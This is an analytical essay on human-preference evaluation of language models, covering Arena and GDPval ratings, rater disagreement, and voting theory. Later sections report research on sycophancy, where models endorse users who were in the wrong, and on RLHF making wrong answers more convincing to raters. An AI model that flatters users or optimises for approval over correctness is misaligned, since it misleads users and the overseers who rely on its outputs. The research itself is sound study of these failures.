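The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. The scale has to be fixed by choosing a reference point, so a rating of 1500 doesn't mean that a model is good, and it can't be compared with a 1500 on another leaderboard. If every model improved equally, their ratings could all stay the same. A model with a high rating can also have a large preference gap, because it can beat its rivals and still fall far short of what it could do.

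Ratings also depend on the prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3% on film recommendations. Those win rates correspond to rating leads of almost 600 points and about 20 points. The exact figures are uncertain with only 30 prompts per topic, but a leaderboard made up mostly of film questions would clearly put these two models much closer together than one made up mostly of programming questions.

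On the live site, the order of two models can also depend on the prompts. In November 2025 Arena launched a separate category, Arena Expert, for the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* analyzed data from December 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 had a rating of 1460 and Grok 4.1 had 1465. On expert prompts, Claude had 1545 and Grok had 1440. By the formula, Grok should win about 51% of votes between them on general prompts, and Claude about 65% on expert ones. These ratings are already adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, which Arena calls style control.

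Arena summarises the shift as an "expert advantage" of +85 for Claude and −25 for Grok. Each figure depends on how Arena aligned two scales that have no common zero, but the 110-point difference between them does not. That difference could come from harder prompts, more demanding voters or both, because the category changes prompts and voters together.

Ratings also depend on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models, and they noted that the votes measured helpfulness but not safety. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out that the public also changes over time, so ratings from 2024 and 2026 reflect a different public as well as different competing models.

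### GDPval: professionals comparing finished work

A designer who worries about hobbyists and short prompts can instead ask experienced professionals to compare finished pieces of work, as Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) did in *GDPval*. The benchmark is from OpenAI, and its name refers to gross domestic product.

The tasks cover 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and property managers. These were chosen from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output, and are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings in those sectors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a human expert produced. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours. At least three other people reviewed each task.

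Patwardhan and colleagues give the example of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The model receives one document listing the steps for booking a guest residence and another containing screenshots, and must produce an illustrated, professionally branded manual for the concierge team. A wrong step would be an error, but a concierge has to judge whether the manual is easy to follow.

The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which 220 are public. For each of these 220, professionals in the relevant occupation saw the request and reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their choice in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers had each model attempt each task three times and had three people grade each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

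The labels were hidden, but the researchers admit that graders may have guessed some of them. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, from 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest of the seven models tested. Claude did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy, so the ranking depends partly on how much graders care about appearance. The most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions.

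Scores rose quickly. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these figures in April:

| Model | Better than or as good as the expert |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

After that, OpenAI moved away from this measure in its announcements. Its *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, instead lists GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks, but AI judges replace the professionals and compare the models with each other, so the latest results are ratings. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro third with 1856. Each rating has an interval of about 26 points either way, so the order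 of these three is uncertain. The ratings are relative to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Artificial Analysis fixed at 1600.

The two versions don't obviously agree. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the June 2026 edition set the rating of the human experts' work at about 1,000. OpenAI's July table gives GPT-5.5 a rating of 1,494 on that edition. The formula implies that the model would beat the experts about 94% of the time, but OpenAI's April figure was 84.9%, even with ties included. The judges may not be the only cause of the discrepancy, because the model had different tools in the two tests and predicting across a gap of almost 500 points relies heavily on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to read the newer ratings as if professionals had awarded them.

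GDPval's original design has a clear advantage over Arena's ratings because it compares every model with the same human work. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% is therefore meaningful without reference to other models. It is a weaker measure of how well a model would do a whole job, because the tasks come with complete instructions and need no conversation with colleagues or clients. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

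### Choices for a designer

Arena and GDPval differ in nearly every respect, and the arguments for one are mostly the arguments against the other.

Volunteers are cheap and plentiful, and they know what they wanted when they wrote the prompt. Professionals are more likely to know whether the answer is any good, and GDPval's graders have time to check, though they too disagree fairly often. Professionals are also expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a grader's first review of a task takes 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, 1,980 separate reviews would cost about $170,000 for each model, although graders who rank several deliverables together would need less time. A developer can't easily repeat this every week to test new versions.

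If users write their own prompts, the test reflects what people actually ask models to do, and developers can't train on the questions in advance. But no two models answer the same set of prompts. Fixed tasks allow a much cleaner comparison and let others repeat the test, but they can end up in training data, and this risk grows once they are public.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, from September 2025, describes a leaderboard that collects comparisons during ongoing chats. One conversation can contain several comparisons, and the model answering the user may change along the way. Collecting votes this way captures more of ordinary use than a site built for comparing models does, but later prompts depend on earlier answers.

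Judging a single answer is quick and works well for a poem or a factual question. Answers in the early Arena data averaged 269 tokens, about 200 words. Many people now give models work that takes hours and produces files, which a vote on one message can't cover. Graders can compare the finished work instead, but if they see only the result, they won't know whether the model deleted something along the way. Arena has therefore added Agent Arena, a separate evaluation for models that work over many steps.

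Allowing ties changes the ratings. Forcing a choice makes people pick at random when they see no difference, which adds noise. Allowing ties avoids this, but the analyst must then decide how to count them. In the Bradley–Terry fit, a tie can be entered as half a win for each side. A hundred ties then have the same effect as 50 wins and 50 losses, although in the second case people had strong and opposite opinions. If the analyst also treats "both are bad" as a tie, two excellent answers count the same as two useless ones, and the ratings lose the only information the votes gave about absolute quality.

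GDPval's headline figure counts a tie as a success for the model. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, lists wins alone as a separate measure. Counting ties raises the score at which a model equals the expert. If two equally good workers tie in a fifth of comparisons, each wins 40% and scores 60% on "wins or ties". If there are any ties, a model that scores 50% on that measure is still behind the expert.

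Fixed tasks also help measure the preference gap because researchers can run the same model on them twice. Patwardhan and colleagues did this with GPT-5, adding a long prompt the second time that told it to turn its documents into images, look for cut-off text and fix what it found. With the prompt, the stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

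GPT-5 could already inspect its documents, but it did so in only 15% of cases without the prompt, compared with 97% with it. Most of the 5-point gain therefore looks like a preference gap and not a lack of ability. The prompt also supplied some knowledge, such as which fonts display properly on other people's computers, so some of the 5 points may not belong to the gap. However, a better prompt might have revealed a larger gap. Arena could make a similar comparison because it lists some models both with and without extended reasoning, but its overall ranking mixes these versions in with all the others and doesn't report the difference separately.

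## When people disagree about which answer is better

People who compare the same two answers often pick different ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Even experts with more than an hour for each comparison disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues report that GDPval's professionals agreed 71% of the time under those conditions.

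Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed with the researchers from about 65% of the time, for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. For *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, students agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless.

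High agreement can be misleading when one model nearly always wins. In the expert check of Arena votes by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo took part in every comparison, and agreement varied with its opponent:

| Opponent | Visitors with each expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |

One expert preferred GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-3.5-Turbo 82.5% of the time, and the other did 89.4% of the time. If they had picked it at those rates without reading the answers, they would still have agreed about 76% of the time, ignoring ties. They actually agreed 79.4% of the time, which is barely higher. Chiang and colleagues attribute the disagreement between experts mostly to prompts with no ground truth, where a sensible person could argue for either answer.

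Disagreement limits how well anything can predict a single vote. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers answer A. A predictor that doesn't know who is voting can do no better than name the majority's choice, and it will be right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$. Two raters picked at random agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% is compatible with different limits on how accurately a model can predict raters' choices. If every pair of answers split raters 84 to 16, the best predictor would be right 84% of the time. If raters were unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, it would be right only 73% of the time. The limit for Ouyang and colleagues' contractors lies between these figures, so their reward model, which was right 72.4% of the time, could have been almost at that limit or 11 points below it.

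### Carelessness and taste

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, which more votes can cancel out. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But if people want different things, adding raters only gives a more precise estimate of the majority's size.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why raters disagree in two collections of comparisons. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs for helpfulness. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all the preferences were slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Some raters strongly preferred one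 answer and others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted the likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Level of technical detail | 10% | 10% |
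| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In some comparisons, raters could reasonably prefer either answer. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is a kind of database. One model described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other printed only a database prompt.

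Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences, not mistakes. That is probably right, but their method can't confirm it. A rater who happens to pick the shorter answer at random leaves the same record as one who prefers short answers. Showing raters the same pair again a week later would distinguish random choices from preferences. Some voting is certainly arbitrary. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found over 1,000 Arena prompts that were only a greeting, such as "hi there". Voters chose a winner in 79% of these cases, although the answers often hardly differed.

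Reward models tend to hide this disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, its ratings of the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed and 1.34 points where raters strongly preferred opposite answers. A chatbot trained on those rewards would learn to favor one side's preferred answer almost as strongly as if everyone had agreed.

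### What a majority hides

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company whose chatbot advises school students on applying to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users come from richer families and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This benefits the majority a little, but poorer students lose advice they may need to afford college.

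Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B includes it, and that 60 of 100 students slightly prefer A while the other 40 strongly prefer B.

| | Students who prefer it | Gain for each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Answer B | 40 | 5 | 200 |

Answer A wins the vote 60 to 40, a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale, even though answer B does more than three times as much good. A vote records which answer someone prefers, but not how much they care.

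Family income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's votes but is not an input to the formula or reward model. The instructions to raters can also be hidden context, for instance when a developer pools votes from raters who were told to judge helpfulness with votes from raters who were told to judge harmlessness.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what happens when someone fits the Bradley–Terry model to such votes. With unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, it ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average share of votes an option wins against each of the others. Borda count is an old voting rule with well-known oddities. Suppose 60 people rank three models in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A:

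| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Model C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats both B and C, but B gets the highest rating because everyone prefers it to C. If the site removed C, A would lead. The order of two models on a leaderboard can therefore depend on which other models people compare them with.

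Siththaranjan and colleagues show that votes recover the order of average benefit if hidden context only adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every option. The grant example doesn't meet this condition, because income changes the value of one answer far more than the other. They also prove that no method can recover the right order in every case from comparisons alone, however many votes it has.

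Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, which should be wide where hidden context matters. They tried it on data in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time. A model that predicted ranges and ranked answers by the bottom of the range did so 13.4% of the time. It was almost as good at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts, with 66.2% of choices correct against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Ranking by the bottom of the range works well when people disagree about harm, but it would be a poor way to settle differences of taste, such as whether a long poem is better than a short one.

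### How much benefit a ranking can miss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad the loss can get. They define distortion as

$$\frac{\text{average benefit of the best option}}{\text{average benefit of the option the votes select}}$$

in the worst case over every possible population of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that votes always find the best option.

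The theorem assumes that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, that there are unlimited votes, and that chance decides which pairs people see. It also assumes that each user votes according to their own Bradley–Terry formula. If options $x$ and $y$ are worth $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ to a user, that user picks $x$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big),$$

where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent voting.

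This last assumption matters because how consistently people vote indicates how strongly they prefer an answer. If the gains in the grant example are scaled down to 0.2 and 1, then with $\beta = 5$, the students who slightly prefer A vote for it 73% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B vote for B 99% of the time, so A gets 44% of the votes and B wins. With $\beta = 20$, the first group votes for A 98% of the time, and A wins with 59%, because a slight preference now produces almost the same votes as a strong one.

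Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user votes once and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}} .$$

The proof uses a hypothetical population in which a small minority gets a lot from one model and nothing from the others, while everyone else gets a little from every model except that one. With the right group sizes, every pair of models splits the vote evenly, so the votes don't show which model is the valuable one.

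A Bradley–Terry ranking has a distortion between $D$ and $D^2$. For $\beta = 5$, these bounds are 2.5 and 6.4, so in the worst case the top-ranked model gives users less than 40% of the average benefit that another model would. As $\beta$ grows, the ranking's distortion becomes at least about twice the minimum possible. Another voting rule, maximal lotteries, achieves that minimum. It picks a random mix of options that no other option would beat in more than half of votes on average.

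Gölz and colleagues apply this directly to Arena and add that the distortion can have no upper limit if a site shows some pairs much more often than others. Arena does favour new and highly ranked models, but it reweights votes to imitate equal sampling of pairs, which should reduce the problem. These results all describe worst cases. Nobody has shown that real users resemble the population in the proof, and the theorem gives no estimate of how much benefit today's leaderboards miss.

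### Rankings change with the people asked

The best evidence on real users comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the UK and US populations. Participants talked to chatbots about their values, about issues that people around them disagree on, and about whatever they liked. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and participants scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the scores less.

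The rankings changed depending on who took part. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 was 4 places lower among people in the US, a small Llama model was 7 places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was 7 places higher in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since random samples of 100 people weren't enough to separate the top ten models clearly. Some of the questions also differed between regions. However, participants who typed nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?", still preferred different answers.

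Many people preferred a different model to the most popular one. In the US sample, a participant who saw the most popular model beside three others would choose it only 45% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. When 100 American men chose, the US population as a whole was less satisfied than when a representative group of 100 did. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off, much like the minority in the grant example.

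*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) concludes that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most users. The researchers used an early set of Arena votes from 13,383 people and calculated a separate ranking of up to 20 models for each of the 115 people who had voted at least 25 times. They then measured how well each person's ranking matched the overall one, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry ratings.

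These figures probably exaggerate how much people differ. The average user in the sample wrote 59 prompts, so each of 20 models would come up about six times. With so few votes, the typical error in a model's rating is about 140 points. If the models' true ratings had a standard deviation of 100 points and all users shared the same taste, I roughly calculate that their individual rankings would still correlate with the true one at only about 0.6. An average of 0.43 leaves some room for real differences, but not a lot. The figure of 0.04 may be mostly due to the Bradley–Terry fit, which is unreliable with a handful of votes because a model that loses its only comparison gets an extremely low rating. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the averages but did not report how much sampling error alone would lower them.

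The researchers also predicted people's ratings from the topics and style of their prompts. Compared with predicting the average for everyone, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. But they tested the predictor on only 18 people, the same 18 they had used to choose its design.

*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) provides more convincing evidence because its experiment included a control group of prompts. Rewriting test prompts to suit a particular kind of user often changed which model came out ahead, while neutral rewordings mostly did not. AI judges made the subjective comparisons, so the result is indirect evidence about people.

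### Letting users build their own ranking

If people want different things, a leaderboard could let them choose which votes count. Jung and colleagues built such a tool from 135,634 Arena votes cast on 53 models between April and July 2025. Users pick the topics they care about, give each a weight and get a new ranking.

The overall ranking reflects the mix of prompts on the site, about 30% of which concerned programming and AI. Its correlation with the ranking for home maintenance was above 0.93, but its correlation with the ranking for data processing and analysis was only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics. The overall ranking would therefore be a poor guide for a company choosing a model to analyse spreadsheets.

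The price is precision. Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 medium-sized topics and 400 narrow ones. If votes were spread evenly, each model's rating would have roughly the following 95% interval, treating its opponents' ratings as known:

| Votes used | Votes per model | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 5,100 | ±10 points |
| One medium topic | 97 | ±69 points |
| One narrow topic | 13 | ±190 points |

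Dividing the votes into 53 equal parts makes each interval about seven times wider, and restoring the original precision would take 53 times as many votes. Someone who browses many topics will also find surprising results by luck. Across 53 models and 53 topics, about 140 of the 2,809 combinations would pass the usual test for statistical significance even if no model had any special strengths. MiniMax-M1's lead in mathematics is far too large to be luck, but luck could explain many smaller surprises.

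Choosing topics doesn't remove disagreement within a topic either. If the leaderboard had a category for college advice, other voters would still outvote the students who need the grant. Separating those students' votes would require more information about voters, and each extra division would widen the intervals again.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Everything so far assumes that the aim is to give people what they prefer, and that the difficulty is combining their preferences fairly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its role, as a good doctor or secretary does, and that the people affected by the system should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standards might include being honest about uncertainty, respecting the user's own values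 and refusing to harm others.

One of their examples is a chatbot that can write stories that infringe copyright. Most users might say they would enjoy it, so adding up their preferences would favour it. But whether a chatbot should do this also matters to the writers whose work it copies, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. For judgements about harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would affect most. They also question whether anyone can compare gains between people without a moral argument. That doubt applies to the 60 and 200 in the grant example, which treat one student's unit of benefit as equal to another's.

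The objection is strong for political questions. Jung and colleagues found 81 decided votes on political or historical disputes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. Voters chose the answer that took a side 54% of the time, which is too close to half to show a preference either way. The result could easily change with a different set of voters, but whether an assistant should take sides shouldn't depend on who visited the site that month.

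The best reply is that standards still require human judgement. Someone has to decide what the standards are and whether a given answer meets them, and people disagree about both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that RLHF already uses preferences as data for learning standards when raters judge which answer is more truthful or harmless. On that view, researchers would still collect comparisons, but they would ask a more specific question and think harder about whom to ask. Agreement was higher on harmlessness than on helpfulness in *RMB*, which hints that a narrower question may also divide raters less, though harmlessness may simply be easier to judge.

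*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that a negotiated standard may endorse harmful values if the negotiating parties hold them. It proposes a fixed minimum that no agreement could override, which raises the question of who sets it.

The two views are easier to reconcile for some disagreements than for others. When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help with something dangerous, judging the answers against a standard seems better than counting votes. When they disagree about length, the standard depends on preferences, because a good assistant would find out what the user wants. Suppose a model writes long answers by default but can write short ones when asked. It has a preference gap only for people who like short answers. Researchers could measure that gap by asking each person to compare the default answer with one adapted to their stated wishes,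 then reporting the results for each group separately.

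## Whether raters notice what is wrong

A vote records approval, meaning that someone judged an output to be good, or better than another. Correctness depends on a ground truth, which stays the same however people vote. People can prefer different poems and all be right about what they like, but a tax calculation can be wrong even when everyone who checks it agrees on the answer.

Approval can rise without any change in correctness. Suppose raters accept or reject single answers. Write $c$ for the share of answers that are correct, $t$ for the share of correct answers that raters accept, and $f$ for the share of wrong answers that they accept, known as the false positive rate. The share of all answers that raters accept is then

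$$c\,t + (1-c)\,f .$$

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If its wrong answers become more convincing and raters accept 65% of them, its approval rate rises to 72.5%, although the model is right no more often than before.

Researchers cannot work out $f$ from votes alone. They also need questions with known answers, people who check more carefully than the raters did, or data on what happened to people who relied on the output.

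### Factual errors in confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. A different group scored the same texts for overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers estimated that, of the ten kinds of error, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less.

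The small measured effect of factual errors on overall scores doesn't show that people care little about facts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 when marking refusals but only 0.64 when marking factual errors. Unreliable marks make an effect look smaller than it is, and the people who scored quality may not have noticed the errors at all. Either way, an overall score contains little information about factual errors.

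In a second experiment, the researchers generated 1,500 new texts by giving models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. They carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, with more missed in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false.

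Hosking and colleagues supplied the "expert" labels themselves and knew what they expected to find, which is the study's weak point. They concede that these labels are not strictly unbiased. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is a less likely explanation of the result. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that a model had written for a different request, and crowdworkers scored it lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time.

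Crowdworkers also marked these misplaced answers as containing more factual errors and contradictions, although pairing an answer with the wrong question doesn't make it false. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then affects how they judge everything else. If so, asking raters a separate question about accuracy will help less than a designer might hope.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, studied what drives real votes on Arena. They assessed both answers in about 5,200 comparisons on 29 properties, from politeness to the number of severe errors, using GPT-4-Turbo for nearly all the properties. They then estimated how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the others. They did the same for GPT-4-Turbo's own choices between the answers.

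| The answer has fewer | Share of human votes it wins | Share of GPT-4-Turbo's choices it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49% | 50% |
| Moderate errors | 52% | 58% |
| Severe errors | 63% | 76% |

On Arena's scale, having fewer severe errors is worth about 90 points to voters and having fewer moderate errors about 17. Minor errors make no clear difference.

The contrast between human voters and GPT-4-Turbo is partly circular, because GPT-4-Turbo was choosing between answers whose errors it had identified. The human figures avoid that problem, but any mistakes in GPT-4-Turbo's labels would still pull them towards 50%. The researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had detected. The figures also don't show whether voters missed an error or saw it and didn't mind.

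Voters also disliked answers in which a model admitted its limits, especially in casual conversation and in response to unsafe requests. They may have had a good reason, since a needless refusal doesn't help the user. But a voter who doesn't know the answer can't tell a needless refusal from an honest "I don't know", so a model that guesses confidently will tend to beat one that declines to answer when it can't do so reliably.

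A little algebra shows when missed errors merely add noise and when they reverse a ranking. Take pairs in which one answer is accurate and the other is false. Suppose a voter catches the error with probability $q$ and then picks the accurate answer. A voter who misses it picks whichever answer has the more attractive style, and the false answer has it in a share $s$ of pairs. The accurate answer then wins with probability

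$$1 - s\,(1-q) .$$

If style has nothing to do with accuracy, $s$ is one half, and the accurate answer wins a majority as long as voters catch any errors. More votes will then reveal the more accurate model. If false answers have the better style in 80% of pairs, voters must catch more than 37.5% of the errors. Otherwise the less accurate model will win, and more votes will make that result more certain.

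### Answers that agree with the user

A false answer can win votes through its style or by agreeing with the user. When users in the Arena data had expressed an opinion, voters favoured support for that opinion over any other property. When a prompt contained a mistake or a bias, voters paid little attention to whether the answer corrected it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) found a similar pattern in comparisons that Anthropic had collected and released. Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was highly predictive of whether people preferred it, as were its truthfulness and assertiveness. Raters therefore reward accuracy, but they also reward agreement, which is easier to see.

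*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* also describes an experiment with prompts in which a user stated a common misconception. People who hadn't written the prompts chose between a truthful correction and a convincingly written answer that agreed with the misconception. They sometimes preferred the second, and they had more trouble telling the two apart as the misconceptions became more challenging. They were taken in by a plausible explanation of something they didn't know much about. Vanity can't explain their choices, because they had no stake in the misconception.

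Advice about a quarrel is a harder case, because the person asking does have a stake and there is no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average.

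The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States:

- **An imagined conflict (804 people).** Each person imagined being someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the behaviour. The tone was either warm or machine-like.
- **The same with a stated source (801 people).** The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. AI had written all of them.
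- **A real conflict (800 people).** Each person recalled a quarrel from their own life and discussed it over eight turns with a model that researchers had set up to be either flattering or critical.

The first version of the study, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), contained only the first and third experiments. The second experiment, added later, repeated the main result with new participants.

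| Change with flattery | Imagined conflict | With stated source | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality score for the reply | +0.64 points | +0.90 points | +0.46 points |

The increases in quality scores, which are on a seven-point scale, were between 9% and 15%. In the first and third experiments, people were also 13% more likely to say they would return to the flattering model for similar questions. Many participants described the flattering models as objective, fair or honest. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

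Flattery seems to have served people worse in the imagined conflicts, where it contradicted the forum's verdict. That verdict is an outside standard, though it reflects the norms of one online community. The real quarrels had no verdict, and some of those participants were surely in the right. But Cheng and colleagues assigned people to the two models at random, so about the same share of each group should have been in the right. The flattering model sided with its users whatever they had done, and its quality scores still rose, so those scores can't have been measuring how well it judged the quarrel.

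Two features of the design limit how far these numbers apply to leaderboards. The study compared endorsement with disapproval and left out balanced replies, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Each person also saw only one kind of reply, whereas a voter on Arena would see the critical answer beside the flattering one. Seeing both might make the voter think again, or might only make the criticism more annoying.

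Participants trusted a reply less and scored it lower when they believed that an AI system had written it, but the reply influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral also made no difference to that judgement. A correction that removes friendly wording from the comparison would therefore not remove this kind of flattery, which lies in what the answer endorses.

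### Wrong answers that training has made convincing

In the studies so far, raters judged models as they were. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested raters on a model's answers from before and after RLHF, using questions whose correct answers were known. This let the researchers see whether training a model for approval also makes its answers more accurate.

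The first task was reading comprehension. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose an answer and argued for it. The answer was correct if it matched the choice of several careful readers with no time limit. The second task was to write programs for difficult algorithmic problems. A program was correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

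The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming, to imitate good solutions. Then they trained them further with reinforcement learning, using three different rewards:

- For reading, a general reward model that had learned from Arena votes.
- Also for reading, a specialised reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments. Those people had no time limit.
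- For programming, a simple rule that gave a reward if the program passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, raters had relied on a few simple tests of their own, and the rule agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as raters agreed with each other.

For each task, raters judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had written them before or after this training. No rater saw the same question twice. For reading, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more money for correct judgements.

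| Reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. In the specialised reading case, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

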